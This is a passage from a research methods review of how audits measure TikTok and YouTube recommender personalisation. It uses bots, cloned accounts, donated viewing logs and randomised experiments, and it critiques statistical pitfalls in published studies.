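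A content measure is easier to interpret when researchers choose the user's interests in advance. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* created accounts that searched for one topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched only videos on that topic in the For You feed. Other accounts ran at the same time and skipped every video. A language model classified the videos from their captions, hashtags and creator profiles. The table shows each topic's share of the next 200 videos.

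| Topic | Accounts that watched the topic | Accounts that skipped everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |

These differences are good evidence of personalisation because the accounts behaved differently at the same times and in the same places. But a real user has many interests and rarely skips everything else, so the figures don't measure how personalised an ordinary feed is.

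### Overlap between feeds

Another approach is to count how many videos two users' feeds have in common. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran pairs of matching bots on TikTok's website in the summer of 2021. In most tests, one bot performed an action such as liking certain videos while its twin only scrolled. In 11 control tests, both bots only scrolled.

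Even in the control tests, the two feeds differed in 66% to 70% of their videos. They differed by a similar amount in creators and by 59% to 60% in hashtags. A 70% difference between two real users' feeds is not enough to show that TikTok personalised them heavily, because the feeds of two identical accounts that take no action can differ just as much. Boeker and Urman therefore subtracted this random variation before estimating the effect of any action. They found that location affected the overlap more than the language setting did. Two bots in the United States generally had more videos in common with each other than with a bot in Canada, even though all of them used English.

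Donors don't have twin accounts, so researchers can't measure the random variation in a donated log directly. They could compare pairs of donors from the same region and week, but those donors would still differ in their interests and in when they opened the app. Two strangers' feeds are also likely to have almost no videos in common. Two football fans may see different clips of the same match and so share no videos, as a football fan and a baker might. Counting shared creators or content groups would distinguish these pairs better than counting shared videos.

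### If tastes differed but the recommender treated everyone alike

Suppose TikTok picked each person's videos at random from the same large pool, while users kept their own tastes. A good measure should then show no personalisation. The measures discussed above would give different results.

| Measure | Result without any personalisation |
|---|---|
| Exploit share | About the same average as in shuffled feeds, but higher for users who like or finish more videos |
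| Viewing time in each user's top five groups | Concentrated, with different top groups for different users |
| Number of videos in each content group | Similar for everyone, apart from chance |
| Overlap in videos | Close to zero, because random draws from a large pool rarely coincide |

Viewing time is especially misleading here. Suppose two people each receive ten videos, one from each of ten groups. One watches the football video for 60 seconds and skips the other nine after three seconds each. Football takes up 69% of that person's viewing time but only 10% of the feed. The other person does the same with baking. Their viewing times suggest two different feeds, even though TikTok sent them both the same mix of groups.

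Researchers should measure personalisation by counting impressions, including the videos that users skipped. They could divide each log into odd and even days and compare the mix of content groups. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the CHI study used to compare participants' sessions with their own histories, is a suitable measure. It is zero when two mixes are identical and increases as they become less alike. If someone's odd days resemble their own even days more closely than they resemble other people's even days in the same region, the feeds differ in a lasting way that chance and location don't explain.

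Users' tastes could still affect this comparison when the feed isn't personalised. Someone who searches for football every evening will have a log full of football even if their For You feed is random. Researchers should therefore check whether the difference between users remains after excluding views that may have come from outside that feed.

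## Whether a log can show how the recommender responds to a user

Evidence that people's feeds differ does not show what made them differ. Many practical questions about recommenders concern how they respond to users, such as whether skipping unwanted videos makes them stop appearing, or whether finishing one sad video brings more. A viewing log lists what TikTok showed before and after each video the user watched or skipped, but the user's behaviour is only one of several things that affect what TikTok shows.

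### The comparison that a log lacks

In simplified form, each recommendation depends on five things:

next video = f(user's past, available videos, other users, platform tests, chance)

A log records only part of a user's behaviour, and what the recommender shows also depends on other things. The supply of videos changes with the news and the seasons. The recommender also learns from people with similar tastes, so a video that they finish may reach a user whose own behaviour hasn't changed. Platforms also run tests in which randomly chosen accounts get different ranking rules. Chance can have a large influence too. When Boeker and Urman ran identical bots, the bots' feeds differed in about two-thirds of their videos.

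A claim about how the recommender responds to a user's action compares the feed the user received with the one they would have received had they acted differently. Suppose a user finishes a video about anxiety, and four of the next 50 videos concern mental health. Let Y(watch) be the number of mental health videos in those 50, and Y(skip) the number there would have been if the same user had skipped the video at the same moment. The effect of watching is Y(watch) − Y(skip), but the log contains only Y(watch).

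Researchers can instead compare the feed after many watched videos with the feed after many skipped ones. The difference between the two averages has two parts:

observed difference = effect of watching + difference that would have existed anyway

The second part is zero only if people watch and skip at comparable moments, and they usually don't. Someone who is worried may finish more videos about anxiety and also search for the subject, and the searches would change the feed even if TikTok ignored which videos they finished. A larger log would give a more precise estimate of the sum of the two parts but wouldn't separate them.

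Researchers also have to specify what the user does afterwards. A person who finishes one video about anxiety will probably finish some of the next ones too, and each of these can change the feed again. A count over the next 50 videos therefore combines the effects of all of them. To isolate the effect of the first video, researchers would have to keep the user's later behaviour the same whether or not the user finished it. They can do this with a program but not with a donor.

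### The Washington Post's 1,100 donors

In 2025, the Washington Post used donated logs to try to measure how TikTok's recommender responds to users. More than 1,100 volunteers shared six months of their TikTok history, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025). The Post's Online Journalism Awards entry, *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’*, calls this the largest database of TikTok user data ever assembled and contrasts the histories with the sock puppet accounts that earlier journalists had relied on.

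One analysis concerned time spent on the app. Pasricha (2025), in *Analyzing TikTok Usage*, describes a chart of 800 American participants, arranged from the least to the most active at the start of the study. The least active increased their use most. Gallagher (2025), in *When TikTok Time Adds Up*, gives the averages:

| | Start | After 1 week | After 1 month | After 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
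| Light users, minutes a day | 32 | 45 | 54 | 71 |
| Heavy users, hours a day | About 4 | About 4 | About 4 | About 4 |

Part of this rise may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Someone who normally watches for an hour a day but was travelling in the first week would count as a light user and then appear to double their use. Regression should also make heavy users' viewing fall, but their viewing didn't fall, so regression is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, a modest rise among everyone, combined with regression, could produce both rows of the table. The panel also has the survivorship problem, since people who had given up TikTok were unlikely to donate.

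The Post's best-known result concerns what it called stickiness. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?*, which reprints the story, describes the method. The journalists downloaded the 14.8 million videos in the histories and sorted them into topics using keywords from the speech and on-screen text. For each video on a topic, they compared how many of the previous 50 videos were on that topic with how many of the next 50 were. They averaged the change separately for videos that users had skipped and videos that users had watched at least 90% of.

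This analysis used the histories of nearly 900 users. On average, 1.3 skips undid the effect of watching one full video about cats or politics, while a mental-health video took 2.2 skips. The Post concluded that TikTok's algorithm favours mental-health content over many other topics and that users have to work harder to get rid of it. One of the users, Amy Russell, had started watching videos about ADHD and later received a diagnosis. About one in 11 videos in her feed was about mental health, and she said that scrolling past them didn't seem to help.

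TikTok called the method incomplete and said that it doesn't "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works." TikTok has an interest in rejecting the finding, and it didn't identify a particular error in the quoted objection. Anyone can still test the method by applying it to a simulated feed in which watching a video has no effect on later recommendations.

### Stickiness in a feed that ignores watching

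Suppose the number of videos on a topic in a user's feed rises and falls for reasons unrelated to what the user watches. Half the time it is rising, from 2 in the previous 50 videos to 4 in the next 50, and half the time it is falling, from 4 to 2. The user watches 60% of the topic's videos while the number is rising, perhaps because the subject is in the news and the videos are new, and 30% while it is falling. The table shows 100 videos from each phase.

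| | Topic rising (+2) | Topic falling (−2) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | 60 | 30 | (60 × 2 − 30 × 2) / 90 = +0.67 |
| Skipped | 40 | 70 | (40 × 2 − 70 × 2) / 110 = −0.55 |

This feed would have been exactly the same if the user had skipped everything, yet watching a video seems to add 0.67 videos to the next 50, and skipping one seems to remove 0.55. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1.2 skips to undo one watch, which is close to the Post's figure for cats and politics.

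The ratio has a second weakness. In the invented feed, the user skipped 110 videos and watched 90, and 110 divided by 90 is also 1.2. This is not a coincidence. Take any two videos on a topic that are no more than 50 places apart. The later one adds one to the "next 50" of the earlier video, and the earlier one adds one to the "previous 50" of the later video. Over a whole log, the rises and falls therefore cancel out, apart from small effects at the two ends. If every video on the topic counts as either watched or skipped, it follows that:

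watched videos × average rise = skipped videos × average fall

average rise / average fall = skipped videos / watched videos

The number of skips needed to undo one watch then equals the number of videos people skipped for each one they watched, no matter how the recommender works. On this reading, the Post's figures would mean that users finished about 31% of mental-health videos (1 in 3.2) and 43% of those about cats or politics (1 in 2.3). The two numbers would match less closely if the journalists left out half-watched videos or calculated an average for each user first.

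The gap between topics may still indicate that people kept receiving mental-health videos although they finished fewer of them, which fits Russell's complaint. If TikTok relied only on finished videos, it should show fewer videos on a topic that people mostly skip. Perhaps mental-health videos get more comments or longer partial views. Stevie Chancellor, a researcher at the University of Minnesota, suggested to the Post that people who see many of these videos may stay longer on the app or spend more money later. The gap could also arise because mental-health videos are longer, which would make the 90% threshold harder to reach.

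Laura Edelson, who collaborated with the Post on a parallel project, suggested another explanation, that people may want videos about mental health only some of the time. An interest that comes and goes would produce the pattern in the invented feed, where the user watches more while the topic is rising and skips more while it is falling.

Researchers could make such an analysis more informative by publishing the average rise and fall as well as their ratio. They could also run two checks that should find nothing if watching really causes the change:

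- **Look backwards.** Watching a video can't affect videos that came before it. If the topic was already rising before people watched, and not before they skipped, the later difference is partly a trend that had begun earlier.
- **Look at the very next videos.** TikTok sends videos in batches, so the next few are often already on the phone when the user reacts. A difference in those videos can't be a response to the reaction.

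It would also help to compare watched and skipped videos of similar length, from the same user and on the same topic, at times when the topic had been equally common in the feed. None of this would rule out another cause that starts at the same moment as the watching. If bad news leads someone to finish a video about anxiety and then search for more, the later change in the feed will come from the search rather than the video. TikTok's data package also omits "Not interested" taps, as iPhone in Canada notes, so when a topic becomes less common in the feed, researchers may attribute the fall to a skip when a tap caused it.

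### Randomising what happens to real users

An experiment can create the missing comparison by randomly assigning what happens to each user. In 2022 Mozilla used its RegretsReporter extension to test whether YouTube's controls stop unwanted recommendations. *Does this button work?* drew on 22,722 volunteers and 567,880,195 videos, about 25,000 per person. The extension gave volunteers a "Stop Recommending" button to press when they didn't want more videos like the one shown.

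Mozilla's *Quantitative study* randomly assigned what the extension's button did for each volunteer who saw it. For some, it sent YouTube a "dislike". For others, it sent a "not interested" message, a "don't recommend channel" message, or a request to remove the video from their watch history. Another group saw no button, but the extension still collected their data. The extension recorded every recommendation, so Mozilla could look for later videos similar to the ones a volunteer had rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of some pairs of videos, and Mozilla used a machine-learning model to extend their judgments to the rest.

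| What the button told YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Volunteers chose which videos to reject but not which message YouTube received, so differences in taste or determination can't easily explain why one message worked four times as well as another. Mozilla concluded that the controls are ineffective, but that conclusion depends partly on what people expect the controls to do. "Don't recommend channel" could stop all recommendations from a channel and still leave many similar videos from other channels.

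The experiment also tested only deliberate feedback. On a short-video feed, most of the information the recommender uses comes from watching and skipping, which outside researchers can't randomise as easily because people won't let a program decide what they watch. The percentages also may not apply to a full-screen feed, because YouTube's thumbnails let people reject a video without starting it.

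*Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) compared each participant's personalised results with unpersonalised ones. Every day, its extension, TubeCapture, ran the same YouTube searches in two windows, one logged in to the participant's account and one in incognito mode. The researchers used the incognito results as the control, reasoning that YouTube doesn't personalise them. Since both windows were open on the same computer on the same day, changes in the news or the supply of videos are unlikely to explain a difference. The design measures the combined effect of everything YouTube knows about an account, so researchers can't tell which action produced the difference. The extension also searched and watched videos on participants' accounts, and it had to delete this activity twice during the study.

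Researchers at MIT planned to randomise the personalisation of YouTube recommendations. *The Long-Term Effects of Personalization* describes an extension that assigns people to one of two groups. The control group sees YouTube's usual recommendations, while the extension replaces some of the treatment group's recommendations with generic ones, similar to those a logged-out visitor would get. The researchers planned for 500 Americans to use the extension for three months. MIT CSAIL's *The Personalization Experiment* adds that the extension records which videos people click, where those videos appear in the list and when people click them. Neither description reports results.

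This design measures how people respond to personalisation, not how the recommender responds to people. The two are hard to separate over three months because a participant who clicks a generic video gives YouTube new information, which may gradually change even the recommendations that the extension leaves alone. Any extension of this kind has the same limit. As Piccardi and colleagues explain, it captures the feed, applies the experimental changes and then displays the result. It therefore controls what the person sees but not what the platform sends.

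### Bots that start from a real history

Researchers can fully control a bot's behaviour, but a new account has no viewing history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed this by having bots watch the videos in real users' histories. Once these videos had shaped YouTube's recommendations to the account, one bot continued with the videos the real user watched next. "Counterfactual" bots with the same history instead chose among YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules.

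Comparing what a real user watched with what a bot watched by relying on recommendations gives an estimate of how much the person's viewing reflected their own choices and how much the recommendations would have produced alone. On average, the bots' videos were less partisan than the real users' videos, especially when the user watched a lot of partisan content. In a second experiment, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. The recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more slowly.

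The study used more than 150 Google accounts, each in several experiments. The program cleared each account's watch history between experiments, and the researchers believed this returned its recommendations to roughly those of an incognito window. If YouTube kept some trace of earlier activity, the copies were not identical. The bots also reproduced only part of a person's past, since YouTube may have other data about that person besides their watch history.

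*When 'For You' Isn't For You* applied the same idea to TikTok's phone app. Its researchers recorded the messages that one account sent to TikTok during scrolling, altered them to appear to come from another account, and sent them again. TikTok received the same viewing history from the second account, although that account hadn't played any videos.

To check these clones, the researchers needed to see what TikTok would recommend next without influencing the recommendations, since even a quick skip is a signal to the recommender. They requested the next 200 videos from TikTok's server without reporting whether anyone had watched them. Four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three new accounts did.

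In a first experiment with cloned cooking accounts, two clones kept watching cooking videos, two skipped everything, and two watched each cooking video and then marked it "Not interested". Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the clones that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The last figure was not significantly different from the share in new accounts. Because the clones had the same recorded history and ran at the same time, the differences between them are direct estimates of how a user's actions affect the feed, which a log lacks.

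The main experiment had five runs for each of three topics. After 200 videos of negative feedback, some accounts went back to watching the topic while others continued as before. The researchers counted a relapse when the accounts that went back received significantly more videos on the topic than the others.

| Topic | Runs in which "Not interested" beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
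|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The statistical tests overstate the strength of the evidence because they ignore the design effect and treat the 400 videos from two accounts as independent. If just 2% of the variation lay between accounts, the 400 videos would provide as much information as 80 independent ones, and the gap between watching and skipping in the cooking experiment would no longer meet the study's 99% standard. The repeated runs are better evidence than any single test, but five runs per topic are too few to establish that betting videos return less often than cooking videos.

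The accounts also behaved unlike most people. They had only one interest, never liked anything, and did not replace the unwanted topic with a new one. A real user who is trying to avoid fitness videos may start watching gardening instead, which would push fitness out faster. The researchers therefore don't claim that real users would get the same results. They add that a statistically significant fall can still disappoint someone who expected the topic to disappear. None of the topics was mental health, so the experiment can't show whether the Post was right about that topic.

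A more lifelike bot would react to each video as a particular person would. For *PersonaAct*, Zhao and colleagues trained AI agents on two people's recorded sessions. An automated interviewer asked each person about their habits, and a model that processes images and sound learned to predict how long the person would watch a video. The agents then used Bilibili, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Kuaishou in place of the two people.

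The imitation was rough. For the first person, the predictions were off by an average of 5.1 seconds, when the median viewing time was 5.0 seconds. For the second, the average error was 19.08 seconds, almost the same as for a general-purpose model with no training on that person (19.09). The interviews contributed little, since removing the resulting profile raised the relative error for the first person by only 2.6%.

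The researchers tested the recommenders by having each agent watch 400 videos in character and then 400 with its preferences reversed, so that it stayed longest on the videos it would normally have left soonest. They compared the mix of topics in the two halves using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 1 in this study.

| | Bilibili | Douyin | Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's agent | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
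| Second person's agent | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

The researchers interpret a low divergence as a sign that a feed is hard to escape. On Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% of the first agent's feed to 6.25% after the reversal. But in a separate test on new Bilibili accounts, agents that stayed in character saw the variety of topics in their feeds shrink by 20% and 40% over 800 videos, so the mix can change without a reversal. The study doesn't report the divergence between the two halves of these unreversed runs, so it can't show how much of the change the reversal caused. With many small categories and only 400 videos in each half, chance alone would also produce a divergence above zero. Running an unreversed copy of each agent alongside the original would solve both problems. Ranking the platforms would still require recording more people, because the figures for Douyin differ more between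 the two agents than most of the platforms do from each other.

### Hidden tests that separate similar accounts

Two accounts with identical histories can still receive different feeds if the platform has put them in different tests. These tests can be large. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a confidential company document that Bloomberg obtained and the press reported on in August 2026. In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm to stop flooding people with harmful content, but kept 10% of American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year to find out whether the safer feed reduced the time people spent on the app.

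The control group included a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's internal review of the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and that almost 10% broke the company's rules. According to the review, the measures against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design". *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) also quotes this statement. TikTok responded that it continues to invest heavily in safety, including in teams that remove rule-breaking content.

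An auditor with this boy's log could have described what he saw accurately, but the log would not have shown that he was in a test. The auditor would probably have explained the feed by the boy's behaviour and TikTok's normal ranking rules, and would have been wrong about the rules. In a panel of 1,000 American donors, about 100 would have had the older algorithm. Because TikTok formed the groups at random, this would not have biased the panel's average exposure, but the average would have combined results from two recommenders. If a donor's feed changed on the day the test ended, the change could have looked like a response to something the donor had just done.

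Tests of this kind affect bots as well. If a platform withholds a feature from a random 10% of accounts, two otherwise identical accounts have an 18% chance of ending up in different groups. When six accounts run side by side, as in the TikTok cloning experiment, at least one would be in a different group from the others in 47% of runs. Researchers can't prevent this, but they can repeat the experiment with new accounts, as that study did, so that one unusual account doesn't decide the result.

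Even asking donors what they did may not help. New York's lawsuit against TikTok alleges that in 2023 the company gave thousands of users a version of its "Algo Refresh" tool that did nothing, so they wrongly believed they had reset their recommendations (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says it regularly tests new features to see how they work in practice. If the allegation is true, a study of donors who said they had used the tool would have mixed real resets with dummy ones. Suppose a real reset reduced an unwanted topic by 10 percentage points and a fifth of the donors had the dummy version. The study would find an average reduction of 8 points, and the researchers could not tell that some of the resets were dummies.

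A list of past tests would let auditors avoid some of these errors. *TikTok's safety experiment* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two US senators asked TikTok for part of such a list in August 2026. They wanted to know about every American experiment in which the company had withheld, disabled, delayed or reduced a safety feature, and how many users each had affected. The dates of each experiment and the group each donor belonged to would be even more useful for an audit.

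### What randomising the ranking adds

Platforms can run experiments on their users, which creates hidden differences between accounts but also lets platforms measure response far better than outsiders can. For example, Luo and colleagues analysed the Chinese experiment with bedtime messages from celebrities, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, using data on 100,000 users from the treatment group and 100,000 from the control group. Boosting the messages' ranking changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a treated user's daily feed, yet it increased late-night use by 14.75%.

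That figure is an average over everyone in the treatment group, including the majority who never received the message. The share who received it was 16.2 percentage points higher in the treatment group than in the control group. Dividing the average effect by 0.162 gives an estimate for the people the boost reached, whose late-night use rose by about 93%. This assumes that being in the treatment group mattered only through the message. Two checks support this assumption. The boost had no measurable effect on users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., or on time spent watching live streams, which the experiment didn't change.

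The platform's logs also showed that, in the eight weeks after the boost ended, games made up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the treatment group than in the control group, and books a 2.4% smaller share. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Randomisation shows that the campaign caused these changes, but not how. The researchers believe that the recommender detected an unmet taste for celebrity content. However, the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% in the eight weeks after the campaign, far less than that of games. They respond that the categories that gained most had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment. A simpler possibility is that treated users spent more time on the app late at night, when the feed may contain more games and fewer books regardless of the campaign. Comparing recommendations at the same hour in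 both groups would help to separate the two explanations.

The treatment group's reactions could also have changed what the control group saw, because the recommender learns from everyone's behaviour. The researchers expect this to make the groups more alike, so they regard their estimates as lower bounds. Clones and bots mostly avoid this problem because a few dozen accounts are too few to retrain a recommender, but for the same reason they can't show what happens when a platform changes its rules for millions of people.

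An outside panel would almost certainly have missed the change in recommendations. Games rose from 3.92% of the feed to 4.07%, less than one extra video a day. A panel of 347 donors, the number Zannettou and colleagues recruited, would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point for a share of that size if differences between people accounted for 5% of the variation. That margin is three times as large as the change.

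## Whether findings agree across methods and last over time

Donated logs may come from an unrepresentative group of users, and sock puppet accounts behave unlike most people. If both methods give the same result, neither weakness is likely to explain it, because two unrelated errors would have to push the result in the same direction. Agreement doesn't rule out an error that both methods share, however. For example, two studies that compare videos by their hashtags will both overlook videos without any.

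Agreement is also weaker evidence when few answers were possible. Two studies that ranked three factors at random would put the same factor first a third of the time.

### What drives personalisation

Boeker and Urman concluded from their 2021 bot experiments that following a creator changes a feed more than liking videos or watching them for longer. They rank likes second in their abstract, but in their summary of results they rank viewing time second by a marginal difference. Vombatkere and colleagues, who used logs donated in early 2022, also named likes and follows as the main influences on the feed.

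The two studies cover overlapping periods but measured different things. Boeker and Urman measured how much an action made one bot's feed differ from its twin's, whereas Vombatkere and colleagues used a scale defined partly by likes and follows. The donated logs therefore add little support to the bot result.

The bot result also depends on the measure. When a bot watched 25% of the length of each chosen video, its feed diverged from its twin's faster than when a bot watched 75%, which suggests that longer viewing matters less. When Boeker and Urman compared hashtags within each feed, they found the opposite.

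### The 2025 attempt to repeat earlier audits

Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues, mostly at Slovakia's Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies, spent about nine person-months trying to repeat these audits with new bots. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, they ran 17 scenarios on TikTok's website in January and February 2025. Each scenario used two new accounts that scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. In most scenarios, the two accounts differed in location, viewing time, likes or follows.

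The team couldn't repeat the original studies exactly. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code didn't work. The team also didn't have the videos that the earlier bots had received, so it couldn't redo the original calculations or separate a change in the recommender from a change in the supply of videos. Some of the 2021 bots had looked for videos about that summer's European football championship, which TikTok was unlikely to recommend in 2025, so the team chose new interests. Some bots had also watched videos of interest for less time than other videos, which the team saw as a design flaw and corrected. These changes were reasonable, but any of them could produce a different result.

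TikTok had also changed. About a quarter of the items in the feed were now advertisements, and one in 20 was a live stream. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times during the study. It banned five bots towards the end and 15 more afterwards, and it banned bots in Italy so quickly that the team had to stop the study there.

Mosnar and colleagues concluded that watching is now the strongest factor in personalisation and following the second strongest, the reverse of the 2021 order. However, their two measures give conflicting results. The first is the drop in average view count from the first 125 recommended videos to the last 125. The researchers expected personalisation to replace popular videos with niche ones, so a larger drop should mean more personalisation.

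| What the active account did | Fall for its control | Fall for the active account |
|---|---|---|
| Liked or followed at random | 18% | 67% |
| Watched random videos for longer | 38% | 2% |
| Liked videos with chosen hashtags or creators | 66% | 64% |
| Watched videos with chosen hashtags for longer | 64% | 70% |

By this measure, random likes and follows had by far the largest effect, and watching random videos for longer had the opposite effect to the one expected. But the controls in the first and third rows were both told to watch every video in full and do nothing else, and their falls were 18% and 66%. Accounts that behave identically can therefore differ by as much as the largest effect in the table.

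The conclusion about watching comes from the second measure, hashtag similarity. Only longer viewing made the active account's feed less like its control's, by 1 to 2 percentage points. Most scenarios ran once, with one pair of accounts, so chance could explain a difference that small.

The team then requested the bots' data packages. The watch histories matched the bots' activity almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same gap, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected. If TikTok ignored likes and follows made on the website, the study can't show how much they matter to people on phones. A few weeks earlier, Karnam and colleagues had found every like in the package of a desktop account, so TikTok may have changed something or treated the accounts differently. Either way, checking the packages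 exposed a possible fault in the bot audit, which researchers would have missed by only comparing the conclusions of two studies.

Another bot study casts doubt on how much watching affects recommendations. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts passively watched many partisan election videos, but their recommendations didn't become noticeably political, so the researchers had to add active searches.

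### When matching numbers measure different things

Mosnar and colleagues found that about 36% of the videos in their bots' feeds matched the bots' interests, and described this as similar to the 30% to 50% found in donated logs. They defined these interests as 34 popular hashtags, including #cat, #fun and #love, and also counted longer hashtags that contained one of these words. Applied literally, this rule would count #education as a match for #cat. The donated-log measure instead compares each video with the user's own earlier behaviour. Because the definitions differ so much, the similar percentages don't show that the two methods agree.

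An apparent disagreement has the same problem. The team reported that two identical bots' feeds were 10% similar, compared with 35% in 2021, and inferred that TikTok's recommendations had become more diverse. But the 35% appears to be the share of videos that two bots had in common, while the 10% is the average similarity in hashtags across all pairs of videos from the two feeds. Suppose two bots receive the same cooking video and the same football video. They have 100% of their videos in common, but only two of the four pairs match, so the average similarity is 50%. The fall from 35% to 10% may therefore come entirely from the change of measure.

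### How much of a feed comes from followed accounts

Videos from followed accounts made up 10.3% of views among Zannettou and colleagues' donors. In Yang and colleagues' later, mostly American panel, they made up less than 15% of views for three-quarters of participants. The low share is therefore not limited to one panel. But neither panel's logs record which part of the app a view came from, so the agreement doesn't show that the share is also low within the For You feed.

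Bots can't easily check these figures because they have followed too few accounts to show how much of a real user's feed comes from accounts the user follows. Zannettou and colleagues' participants followed 350 accounts on average after 120 days. Mosnar and colleagues' bots followed at most 40, and Boeker and Urman's followed one new creator every second session, or about ten in total.

Following accounts could change much of a feed, even though followed accounts supply few videos, if TikTok treats a follow as a sign of interest in a whole type of video. One of Boeker and Urman's bot scenarios is consistent with this explanation. Three of the four creators that appeared most often in the active bot's feed were ones it didn't follow. The researchers suggested that these creators were popular and resembled the followed ones.

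### Political videos before elections

The largest bot audit of the 2024 US campaign found a Republican skew. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, created 21 new accounts a week in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, while a neutral group watched none. All then spent six days on the For You page. Of 567 runs, 323 were complete enough to use.

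*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Nature, 2026) found that accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more content that matched their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Differences in likes, views and followers didn't explain the gap.

The researchers classified videos from their English transcripts, which were available for only 23% of the distinct videos. They found no significant partisan difference between the videos with transcripts and a large sample of those without. The bots were also all new accounts with a single interest, so the result describes how TikTok treats such accounts, not what American voters saw.

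Researchers could have answered that question with donated logs, but Yang and colleagues and the Washington Post used their American panels to study addiction and how the feed responds to users. It is now too late to collect the data from TikTok, because even the longest histories that Karnam and colleagues found covered 455 days and would have stopped including election day by early February 2026.

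Researchers used both bots and donated data to study the German campaign of 2025. About 9.7% of the feed of Bekavac and Mayer's bot was political. In the German donation study, 3.7% of the videos in the average feed had political hashtags, and Wedel and colleagues estimated that about 5% of the donated histories was political. We would expect this gap because the bot followed parties and political media and liked the political posts it found. Its feed therefore indicates what an unusually political user might see, although the donor panel was also more political than most.

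Neither figure is much evidence about the feeds of right-wing voters, few of whom donated data, but bots can imitate such users. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) trained right-wing accounts in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK and found that extreme and borderline posts were slightly more common in the German feed. It could not determine whether campaigning by the AfD caused the difference. This result is compatible with the donors' left-leaning feeds because the two concern different kinds of user.

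### The 2026 audit of polarising topics

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) used more lifelike bots in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. The team, which includes several of the researchers behind the 2025 repeat, ran 68 accounts on TikTok's website through American internet connections. Each account had an interest in US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory, and all but four took one side. The team used a language model to classify whether each video suited the account, based on the video's description and transcript. If it did, the bot watched the video in full, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise the bot skipped it after a second or two.

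In September 2025, the team prepared 32 accounts by having each search for and watch 25 videos on its topic. The accounts then used the For You page for up to about an hour a day over 15 days. They also watched and liked any cooking videos they saw, so the team could compare each topic with a neutral one. The table shows how many videos on its topic each group of eight accounts received.

| Topic | Videos on the topic |
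|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Political videos soon made up 60% to 80% of the politics accounts' feeds. In the other groups, cooking videos eventually dominated. When another 32 accounts began with both cooking and a polarising topic, cooking videos dominated from the start, whatever the topic.

Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses some of these topics, but the bots' own behaviour could have had the same effect. If cooking videos are common and climate videos are rare, a bot that likes both will like far more cooking videos, and TikTok will recommend more of them. They reply that hashtags about vaccines and US politics are similarly popular, yet the feeds differed greatly. But a hashtag's total use doesn't show how many new videos were available that fortnight. Accounts that skipped cooking videos would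 have been a better test.

In January 2026, the team ran four more accounts that liked political videos from both sides. TikTok sent them mostly left-leaning videos, and the left-leaning share rose from about 85% to 90% over nine days (from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale where −1 is all left-leaning and 1 is all right-leaning). The team reports a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²², so chance alone would almost never produce such an imbalance.

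Pecher and colleagues' p-value is misleading because the evidence comes from only four accounts. If each account were equally likely to lean left or right, all four would lean the same way one time in eight. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) shows how much the unit of analysis matters. Ibrahim and Girmay recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour in April 2026. When they treated all 556,946 hourly records as independent, one side of a political dispute seemed to have less reach, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The difference disappeared when they reduced the data to one value per account.

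The two audits trained their accounts differently, and Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that American news in January 2026 may have affected what was popular. The results are therefore not enough to conclude that TikTok favoured Republicans in 2024 and the left in 2026.

### Why findings expire

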